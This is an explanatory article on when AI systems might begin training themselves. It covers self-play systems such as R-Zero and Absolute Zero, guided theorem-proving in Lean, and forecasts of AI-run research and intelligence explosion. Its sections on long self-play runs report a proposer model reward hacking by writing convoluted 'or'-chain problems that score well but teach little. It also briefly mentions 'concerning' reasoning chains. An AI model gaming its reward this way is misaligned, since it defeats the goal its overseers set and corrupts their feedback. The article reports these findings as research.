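# When AI systems can train themselves: what has to be true for self-improvement to begin

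## What it means for an AI system to train itself

An AI system trains itself when it supplies the tasks it practises on, the answers to those tasks, the grades for those answers, or all three. Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, do some of this, but they first learned from text that people wrote, and people still choose the goals of their training. Some forecasters expect AI systems to eventually produce most of their own improvement. They date AI takeoff, the period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, to the moment when that happens.

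The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Much of the older debate was about whether this would take minutes to months (a "hard" takeoff) or years or decades (a "soft" one). When the process begins is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a system training itself.

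### How a model learns, and what people supply

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text, and training changes those weights.

In pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the program adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher one. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) observes that this kind of prediction ties a model to real text, but that it only loosely matches the model's later uses and cannot take the model beyond the data it has seen.

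Post-training turns the base model into a useful one. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The rest works by reward. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker can be a program that runs the model's code against tests, a proof verifier, a person who picks the better of two answers, or a "reward model" that has learned to predict such picks. For tasks with many steps, developers build training environments, which are simulated tasks with rules and a score.

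Self-training depends heavily on the choice of checker. Human preferences express what people want by definition, as Schaul points out, but a process that needs them cannot run without people. A reward model removes that need, but the model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which become more common on unfamiliar material.

People also do a great deal of work that never appears in the training data. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) describes data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, and systems engineers who make small experimental models work at full scale. Other staff look for new training data or ways to generate it, and safety teams check the output. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, much of the daily work is slow and repetitive. Researchers adjust settings,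 run thousands of tests, compare outputs and look for ways to get more from the same hardware. People also set the goals. One researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still choose which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

People supply the data, tasks, verdicts, code, experiments and goals for training an AI system. A machine could take over any one of these while people still supply the rest.

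### From Good's machine to Schaul's tipping point

The idea of machines that improve machines goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". In his best-known line, repeated in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's argument concerns feedback in the development of technology, which can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, which is what readers often picture.

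In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, narrowed the idea and called it "seed AI". By his criterion, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, recursive self-improvement must expand a system's capacity to improve, not just raise its score on some task. The strictest version is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical agent that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

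In 2024, Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shifted the question from design to training. He wrote that the path to superhuman AI includes a "tipping point" at which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself "instead of human sources of data, labels, or preferences". He added that human sources can only grow so far. He thought few systems had reached this stage.

Schaul defines self-improvement differently from Yudkowsky. In his scheme, an agent improves itself if its outputs influence what it later learns from and its performance, as measured by an observer outside the system, rises. The process is recursive if the outputs can serve directly as inputs, as text can for a language model. A model that writes exercises, solves them and learns from the results therefore counts as recursive even if it never gets better at improving itself, whereas Yudkowsky's criterion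 would exclude it. Schaul also argues that a closed loop, a training process that receives nothing new from people or the outside world, can master any skill if it has good feedback, broad enough experience and enough computing power.

Whether a system has passed the tipping point can depend on what "the bulk" is a share of, which nobody has settled. A model might learn from human text in pre-training and then, in post-training, only from exercises it wrote itself. People would have supplied nearly all of its training text, but the model would have supplied most of the material behind its latest gains in mathematics.

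### Three thresholds

Claims about self-training usually concern one of three thresholds:

1. The system makes its own training material. Schaul's tipping point is of this kind.
2. The system runs the training and research process: it picks experiments, writes the code, starts the training runs and selects which changes to keep. Good's machine that designs machines belongs here.
3. Each round of improvement makes the next one larger. An intelligence explosion needs this, and Yudkowsky's growing capacity to improve is meant to bring it about.

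*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes R-Zero, a system that uses self-play, in which copies of a model compete with or set tasks for one another. One copy of a base model, the proposer, learns to write problems at the edge of what a second copy, the solver, can manage. The solver trains on these problems, and as it gets better, the proposer has to find harder ones. People supply no tasks, so R-Zero makes its own training material after pre-training, but the base model it starts from learned from human text.

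R-Zero does not run its own research. Researchers devised the proposer and solver roles, wrote the training program and set the rules for rewarding the proposer, and R-Zero cannot change any of these. The training procedure is the same in the last round as in the first, so a stronger solver does not improve it. Conversely, an AI system that planned every experiment at a laboratory and bought new data from human experts would run the research without making any of the training material.

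Compounding is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because a rising score does not establish it. A fixed procedure can produce better models round after round without getting better itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines what is missing in that case as a successor, created with its producer's help, that achieves a comparable further improvement with less work or a greater one with the same work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a corresponding "swap test" in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. The test gives the improving procedures from an early round and a late round the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. If the later procedure produces the better successor, it has become a better improver. If its advantage also grows over repeated tests, the gains compound.

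Researchers have rarely run this swap test. Of the 114 studies in the audit, 26 claimed a better procedure for making improvements. Twenty-three of those reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal resources, so the claim remains mostly untested. Even if the later procedure did better on the test, the remaining improvements might get harder to find faster than the procedure gets better at finding them. Forecasters express this balance as the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

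### Why the point may be a slope

In the research literature, self-improvement looks more like a range of partial handovers from people to AI systems than a tipping point with a date. A July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts their methods along two axes.

One way to sort the papers is by what the system improves. In 393 of them, it improves its behaviour while in use, for example by revising its answers or rewriting the software around the model. In 340, it improves its weights through training, as R-Zero does. Another 318 concern the checker, and 139 concern AI research itself. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

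The other axis is how far the loop is closed, which depends on who approves an improvement. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the outcomes and control release. At the other end, the system generates, approves and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the work uses the middle arrangement. Systems that close the loop are rare in every category, and rarest in AI research itself. According to the survey, a closed loop has the greatest consequences when the system also rewrites its own standard of what counts as better.

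A-Evolve-Training, the most advanced published case in the survey, shows why it is hard to draw a single line between systems that train themselves and systems that don't. It ran all of post-training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks without human intervention. But people had set the objective and the range of options it could search, so nearly all of the execution was automated and none of the goal-setting was.

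The survey classified publications by reading their titles and abstracts, and its sample leans towards recent and active topics. It also leaves out any work that the leading companies haven't published, so the scarcity of closed loops in the literature is weak evidence about how far those companies have got.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a Chinese preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposes five levels of self-improvement. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, it appeared on 10 September 2026 and had not been peer reviewed. At the lowest level, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, it works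 out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after release. At the highest level, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Improvements count only if they last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems.

Other researchers have begun to use the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, places its method at the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth. According to the preprint, progress along the scale may be uneven across fields, and software engineering will probably have a clearer path than robotics or scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built.

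The scale measures who designs and directs the improvement, which Schaul's tipping point does not. R-Zero writes all of its own exercises, but it would probably rank near the bottom of the scale because engineers designed its procedure.

AI companies do not agree on the term either. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a strict definition. It requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) likewise describes an AI system that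 creates a better one, which creates a better one still. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help more.

In the loosest sense, AI systems began training themselves years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar history inside the company, where people first wrote code themselves, then used chatbots to produce short snippets, and later used agents that write and edit entire files. A laboratory's figures for the share of its code or research that AI now handles fit this loose sense, but they do not show that any round of improvement made the next one larger.

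A gradual handover can still end in an abrupt change of pace. Suppose a round of development has ten steps of equal length, one after another. If AI systems do nine of them instantly, the step that people still perform limits the speed-up to tenfold. Once AI takes over the tenth, the round takes only as long as the computers need to run. AI's share of the work may therefore rise smoothly for years, with most of the acceleration coming only when AI takes over the last few tasks.

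Forecasters and researchers who accept much of this still disagree about what would start a takeoff. Schaul thinks a closed loop of self-training can be enough, given the right feedback and experience. Others, including Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, think a takeoff would start with AI-run research, which would begin in earnest once AI systems match top human researchers and companies can run thousands or millions of copies. More sceptical people expect self-training to keep depending on humans for goals, judgement and contact with the real world. Some expect the loops to work but slow down as the quality of self-generated data falls, computing power runs short or improvements become harder to find.

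## The view that a closed loop of self-training is enough

On this view, a system can keep improving after people stop giving it anything new. The case is strongest where the system writes its own problems and a program checks the answers, because neither step then requires human labour. Mathematics and programming are the usual examples. A proof verifier can check any number of proofs by the same standard.

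Schaul argues that a closed loop of self-training is possible in principle. He deliberately ignores near-term feasibility, and wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet found a method that works. Later experiments have tested parts of his argument, mostly in code and formal mathematics.

### Three conditions for a closed loop

Schaul imagines a sealed system with a learner inside it and an observer outside who measures how well the learner performs. Because nothing enters the system, the observer's measurements can't guide the learning. The learner has to rely on a stand-in within the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul sets three conditions for this to work.

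- **Feedback.** The stand-in has to agree with what the observer wants, and keep agreeing as the learner changes. Without feedback, the system changes but has no direction. With flawed feedback, it gets better at the wrong thing. A learner can correct its behaviour in response to feedback, but it can't correct the feedback, so any flaw that the designers leave in stays there for the learner to exploit. The feedback also has to be informative. A reward that almost never arrives may be accurate and still teach nothing.
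- **Coverage.** The learner's experience has to include everything the observer cares about. A learner that produces its own data stops practising any kind of problem that it stops producing, and its range can narrow from round to round. Accurate feedback doesn't prevent this. A checker that always ranks the better proof higher is no help if the learner never writes the better proof. The system therefore has to seek out unfamiliar material.
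- **Scale.** The learner needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul considers this a practical limit that may be temporary. Fairly simple methods of learning by trial and error have solved problems that once seemed out of reach when researchers gave them enough experience and computing power.

Schaul illustrates the conditions with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. His imagined system contains a learner that reads and writes mathematics, a proof verifier, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The learner earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It can also invent lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones, and store them in a second collection that starts empty. Over time it learns to break theorems into parts, writes more reusable lemmas, and proves a growing share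 of the collection. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer, who wanted only that proof, stops the system.

As Schaul acknowledges, the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a proof verifier is almost never wrong about whether a proof is valid. Coverage is harder, because there are infinitely many true statements, most of them pointless, and a verifier can't identify which lemmas lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the trouble in later experiments has come from choosing what to practise on.

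### Why self-play worked first in board games

Closed loops have already produced superhuman players of board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

AlphaZero begins with a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet examined much. The program plays both sides of the game, and the rules determine who won. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved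 network guides the search in the next games, which provide better training data for the next update.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two hours and an earlier DeepMind Go program in eight. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained version lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. AlphaZero also discovered for itself the twelve chess openings that people play most often. The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

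A board game meets Schaul's conditions unusually well. The rules determine the correct result of every finished game. The opponent is the learner itself, so it improves at the same rate and the games don't become too easy. DeepMind also added random noise to the program's choice of moves so that it would keep trying unfamiliar ones. Solutions in mathematics can also be checked reliably, but the problems don't get harder as the solver improves, so someone or something has to write harder ones.

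### Proposer and solver

Researchers adapted self-play to language models by adding a separate role for writing problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to propose problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the output the program produces. One of the three is hidden, and the solver has to work it out.

Suppose the program reverses a list and then drops the first item. In the task Zhao and colleagues call deduction, the solver gets the input 1, 2, 3 and should predict the output 2, 1. In abduction, it gets the output 2, 1 and should find an input that would produce it, such as 1, 2, 9. In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

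Each round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer looks at a few of its own earlier exercises and writes new ones, with an instruction to make them different.
2. Python runs the programs. The system discards those that fail and records the outputs of the rest, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answers to its own exercises.
3. The solver attempts the exercises, and Python checks its answers.
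4. The training program updates the model on its performance in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with penalties for badly formatted responses. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, because the exercise is too easy or too hard to learn from. Otherwise, the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. An exercise therefore earns less as the solver improves, falling from 0.75 when the solver gets it right in two of eight attempts to 0.25 when the solver gets it right in six.

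All the exercises were about code, but the models also got better at mathematics. A general model with seven billion weights gained 10.9 points on average across mathematics tests, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. Models that other researchers had trained on coding problems prepared by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models gained more overall. The code-specialised versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On coding and mathematics combined, Absolute Zero beat the best earlier models of its kind by 1.8 points, even though they had practised on tens of thousands of examples selected by people.

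This is good evidence that, for part of post-training, a model can write exercises that work at least as well as human-written ones. It is weaker evidence for a loop that needs nothing from people, because the models had already learned from human text and code. That earlier learning also affected how much they gained. The code-specialised model began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Python also checks only the final answers, so it would not catch the chains of reasoning that Zhao and colleagues call "concerning", which a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes produced.

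*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Absolute Zero, R-Zero and most other systems of this kind judge a proposed problem only by how often the solver succeeds on it.

### Why long runs stall

The solver's success rate on a problem measures how hard the problem is, but not whether it is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues argue that this is why self-play for language models tends to level off. Over a long run, the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. These problems earn a high reward but teach the solver little that it can use elsewhere. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the proposer scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

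They observed this in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, the share of its theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives ("A or B or C") rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the problems the researchers wanted to solve. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a theorem is true if any one of its alternatives is true, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding the easy part of a long statement. The proposer produced more usable problems than before, but the extra practice didn't help the solver with the researchers' target problems.

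Generated problems can also become too alike. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, point out that a model told to make a problem harder often produces a near-copy. Rejecting problems with similar wording doesn't solve this, because the same algorithm can appear under very different descriptions. Their system, EvoTD, keeps a list of programming skills and of features that make a task harder, and searches for combinations it hasn't tried. Over three rounds, the average score of a reasoning model with four billion weights rose from 39.1 to 45.2 across five coding and mathematics tests. The gains were 3.2 points, then 1.7, then 1.2, so improvement slowed each round even with more varied problems. EvoTD isn't a closed loop either, since a separate OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the tasks.

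### Adding a guide

Bailey and colleagues kept the loop and added a third role, a guide that scores each proposed problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer, solver and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model. The guide's weights stay fixed during the run, while the other two learn.

The researchers gave the system 3,323 target problems in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, and ran it for 200 rounds. In each round, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem for every target the solver has not yet solved. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver learns from its correct proofs, and the proposer learns from a reward that multiplies a score for difficulty by the guide's rating.

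The difficulty number is 1 minus the solver's success rate, as in Absolute Zero. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round. Suppose the guide scores problems from 0 to 1. A convoluted problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts has a difficulty number of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. With a guide score of 0.2, it earns a reward of 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clear and relevant problem that the solver gets right in four of eight attempts has a difficulty number of only 0.5, but with a guide score of 0.9 it earns 0.45, provided it is not among the easiest 30%. Without the guide, the convoluted problem would have earned more (0.875 versus 0.5).

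In the experiments, the guide scored from 0 to 8, and the training program rescaled the rewards in each round. The guide awarded up to five points for relevance to the target, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A conclusion with several unrelated alternatives scored zero, however relevant it was. This rule penalized the chains of "or" that the unguided proposer had learned to write.

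### What the guided run achieved

Bailey and colleagues compared methods by measuring the share of target problems each had solved at least once, then fitting a curve to estimate where that share would level off. The guided system's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the targets. The guided system also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This last comparison favours the guided system, because it had made about eight million attempts by then, while ordinary reinforcement learning had made four million.

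The guided model also solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight version of the same prover, which is almost a hundred times larger. But the large model had four attempts at each problem, while the small one had eight in each of 200 rounds, with training between rounds, and a success in any round counted. The result shows how much long training on a particular set of problems can help a small model solve them, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

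The researchers then removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Estimated limit of 67.1% of the targets |
| No guide | Estimated limit of 65.5%, with increasingly convoluted problems |
| No guide, and a proposer that doesn't learn | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than both versions above |
| No guide, and a proposer that doesn't see the targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
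| Full system with a common alternative method for training the solver (CISPO) | Almost the same limit as that method reaches without a proposer |

The guide helped throughout the run, but its effect on the estimated limit was only 1.6 percentage points, and the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered much more. With the targets and no guide, the system kept most of its advantage, and without either it had none. People had chosen those targets, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero start with no such list. The test favours a proposer that sees the targets because it counts only those problems. An untargeted proposer may have taught the solver other things.

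A proposer that doesn't learn runs out of useful problems, because the solver soon masters everything the proposer tends to write. The system is then left practising on the targets alone. The loop also needs variety from the solver, and the last version in the table fails for lack of it. Under CISPO, the solver's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so it solved most problems either every time or not at all. Neither outcome gives the proposer any reward, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

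Even at its estimated limit, the full system leaves about a third of the targets unsolved. Some of these may be impossible to solve, because software translated them into Lean and the researchers could not be sure they had removed every faulty translation. Their fitted curve also assumes that progress eventually levels off. On this evidence, the guide and the targets raise the limit, but the experiment can't show whether a better design would remove it.

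People also supplied a good deal before the run began. The base model already had extensive training in Lean. The targets came mostly from an existing collection of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini helped filter out those that could not be proved. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote 2,048 example responses to teach the guide to use the right format. The researchers also ran a long trial, read the problems the proposer generated, and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down problems with the flaws they found.

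Nothing new entered the system once the main run had started, so it fits the definition of a closed loop. But the trial run supports Schaul's point about feedback, because the proposer had found a flaw in its reward, and people noticed and repaired it. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a practice problem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour practice problems that soon lead to a solution of their target. That would let the system repair some of its own feedback, using Lean's checks on the targets as the outside standard.

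### When proved theorems grow exponentially

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a proposer and a solver would keep expanding the range of theorems they can prove. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems the pair can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds of self-play.

They treat theorems as points in a network. A line can join two theorems only if every solver of the type in question would succeed on them at similar rates. In each round, the proposer starts from theorems with known proofs and moves from each to a randomly chosen neighbour. The system keeps the new theorems that the solver has a reasonable chance of proving, the verifier confirms the proofs, and the next solver trains on them. The result depends on five assumptions:

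1. The system has a supply of theorems with known proofs to start from, such as elementary school problems.
2. Training works. After practising on a sample of theorems with known proofs, the solver has at least a fixed chance, *p*, of proving any theorem of the same kind, apart from a small fraction, *ε*.
3. Difficulty changes gradually. The solver's chance of success differs by no more than *p*/2 between neighbours.
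4. The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite, each theorem has finitely many neighbours, and the network is well connected. If you take any finite group of theorems and add up the lines at each one, at least a fixed share of the total, 1/*κ*, leads out of the group.

The last assumption ensures that the solver always has plenty of new theorems within reach. In a tree-like network where each theorem has four neighbours, at least half of the lines from any group lead out of it, so *κ* is 2. If the theorems formed a single row, only two lines would lead out of any stretch, however long, and the assumption would fail.

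Chen and Li prove that the guaranteed number of provable theorems is multiplied in each round by

((1 − *ε*) / (1 − 1/(2*κ*²)))².

In the tree, 1/(2*κ*²) is 0.125. If training fails on 5% of theorems, the factor is (0.95/0.875)², or about 1.18, so the guaranteed number grows by about 18% a round and reaches about 27 times its original size after 20 rounds. If training fails on 20%, the factor is about 0.84 and the guarantee disappears. Exponential growth therefore requires the failure rate *ε* to be below 1/(2*κ*²). This limit is lower for a less connected network.

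This makes the closed-loop view precise, but the assumptions include much of what its critics doubt. The third rules out sudden jumps in difficulty between neighbouring theorems, and the fourth gives the proposer a reliable way to find the next step. It is not known whether real mathematics meets these conditions, or whether a language model could find the neighbours. The number of theorems can also grow faster than their depth. The proposer moves only one step in each round, so it needs at least a thousand rounds to reach a theorem a thousand steps away, and exponential growth in the number of theorems would not by itself bring the Riemann hypothesis within reach soon.

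Chen and Li also recognise that a solver could keep proving more theorems without learning anything important, for example by working through longer and longer arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can already prove. A solver that can prove theorems in many areas scores higher than one that can prove the same number in a single area.

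The difference matters most when theorems form dense clusters with few links between them, which breaks the fifth assumption. If each cluster has 1,000 theorems and each theorem has five links to other clusters, a proposer that moves at random leaves its cluster about once in 200 steps. Chen and Li design a proposer that favours neighbours leading to less familiar areas, and it would change cluster in roughly five steps out of six. Their guarantee applies only to an idealised family of networks, but their method pursues variety directly, whereas Bailey and colleagues relied on a model's assessment of each problem.

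### Language games where no checker exists

Much human work has no equivalent of Lean. For such work, Schaul proposes "language games", a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Schaul's version, a language game is a set of rules for an exchange between one or more players, with a way to score each player at the end. Debate and negotiation can take this form. Playing a game produces new text to learn from, which helps with coverage, and the score provides feedback.

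Schaul doesn't think any single game would be enough. He compares a closed loop to a circle of philosophers who talk among themselves for thousands of years, and doubts that they could get very far with only one kind of conversation. A scoring rule for all good reasoning would be very hard to write, but people can often write a reliable one for a narrow game. The system would therefore play many narrow games, and a separate critic would decide which were worth playing. This critic could be less precise than a judge of individual answers, because it would only need to keep the games that help overall and could decide after the system had played them for a while. The rules of a game can be written as a program, so the system might eventually write its own games.

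The proposal moves the difficulty from scoring answers to choosing games. Schaul acknowledges that this choice has no well-defined feedback. One candidate is learning progress, which favours games the system is getting better at, but he leaves open whether this would keep the games varied and useful. The Lean experiments give some reason to doubt that it would. Every verdict in them was reliable, but the proposer still drifted towards useless problems because the rule for choosing them was poor.

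Results so far also depend heavily on the checker. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of itself. They find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. Many language games would need a model to score them, so their value would depend on how well a model can learn from its own judgments. Schaul himself would not keep such a system closed in practice. He expects the builders of a superhuman AI to check the process continually, and probably to step in during training to change which games it plays.

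## The view that AI-run research starts the process

A closed loop can master only the fields where it has good feedback. Supporters of AI-run research think a takeoff could begin before anyone overcomes that limit. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can improve AI in all the ways people do now, including buying data, recording experts at work and inventing new training methods.

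Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the threshold as AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new systems. Soon afterwards, automated researchers could outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude. They could improve network design, training methods, data and the software around the model, none of which requires new chips. Forethought calls the resulting acceleration in AI progress a "software intelligence explosion". Computing power would still limit how many experiments the automated researchers could run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought expects these limits to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient.

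### From automated coding to general learning

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over coding and experiments, then the rest of AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that they can already do much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it.
2. The automated researchers write synthetic data, build training environments and design better algorithms. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, this stage takes a few months, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.
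3. One of the new algorithms learns a skill from about as much data as a person needs, or less. Tom Davidson makes a detailed case for this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).
4. AI then learns other kinds of work from a small amount of real-world data. Davidson guesses that, in competitive industries, it would learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

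Whether the process starts depends on automating AI research. The claim that it would then spread to nearly everything else depends mostly on having an efficient learning algorithm. Without one, automated researchers might become superhuman at AI research but still need a vast number of examples to learn each other occupation.

### Why only AI research has to come first

AI research is an unusually convenient field for an AI company to automate. The work happens on computers, programs can check much of the code, and the company already employs the experts. It can watch its systems fail at actual research work, then write demonstrations, tests and training environments that target those failures. It would need other people's data and cooperation to do the same for surgery or law.

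Davidson therefore expects companies to train AI systems for AI research first, along with related fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and general skills such as staying on track through long tasks. Meanwhile, the systems could remain poor at most other jobs.

He concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay even this first step. There is plenty of data about coding but much less that demonstrates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Training by reward has so far improved models mainly on tasks similar to the ones they practised. If that continues, companies may have to create training material for most of the many different tasks in AI research, for example by recording their researchers' screens.

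The acceleration could begin before AI can do every research task. Davidson dates the start to "AI-human parity", when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. The AI systems might still be much worse than people at some tasks and make up for it with speed and numbers. Because each would cover the other's weaknesses, he thinks the two together might make ten times as much progress as the people alone.

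### A learning algorithm that needs little data

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as Transformer points out, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. Davidson expects AI to still have poor sample efficiency when it first reaches parity, so the automated researchers would have to fix the problem themselves.

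One objection is that an algorithm developed on virtual tasks may not work in the real world, since trained models often do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Davidson replies that this confuses a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, works for images, sound and robot control as well as the text it was developed for. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone read, wrote or did abstract mathematics, yet people learn all three.

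AI companies could also test for transfer deliberately, which evolution could not. Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then trying it on very different ones, such as a computer game or specialised accounting software. Researchers would keep adjusting the algorithm until it transferred well, and would also check it on a few real-world tasks.

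He sees several ways to reach human-level efficiency. Researchers could improve the algorithms that train a model from scratch, although he is unsure this would be enough alone. They could improve in-context learning, in which a model learns a skill from material in its prompt without changing its weights. This already takes far fewer examples than training. A model could also use a small amount of real data to generate a large amount of synthetic practice data. If all of these failed, automated researchers could search for a completely different approach.

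Davidson's examples are better evidence that learning algorithms transfer across domains than that an efficient one could be found soon. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of practice matches to learn each game. The Transformer's success with images and sound doesn't mean that it learns from as few examples as a person. Human learning proves that learning can be both general and efficient, but not that automated researchers would find an equivalent within months. Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

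If they did find one, collecting the remaining data might be fairly quick. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of recorded experience per job within four months. He is less certain that companies would share their data, because it may give them an advantage over competitors. An AI developer could offer to train a system that only the company supplying the data could use. That would preserve the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their data.

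### When human material runs out

AI-run research still requires some self-training. Today's models work well with current techniques partly because they were trained on millions of explanations, tutorials and programs written by people. When an AI system invents a new technique, no such material exists. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". AI could fall back below human level at AI research because it would work less well with its own inventions than with the techniques it learned from people.

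The AI system could write up its discovery, but a successor that still needs many examples wouldn't learn much from a few papers. The original system would have to produce many varied examples of the technique in use. Synthetic data is also often less effective than human data.

Data quality presents a similar problem. Companies now improve their training data by filtering out poor material, hiring experts and turning existing software into exercises, all of which draw on what people already know or have built. To train a system well beyond human level, AI would have to create better examples than people could provide. Davidson thinks it could do so by spending longer on each answer, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. AI-run research would then need much of what the closed-loop view requires.

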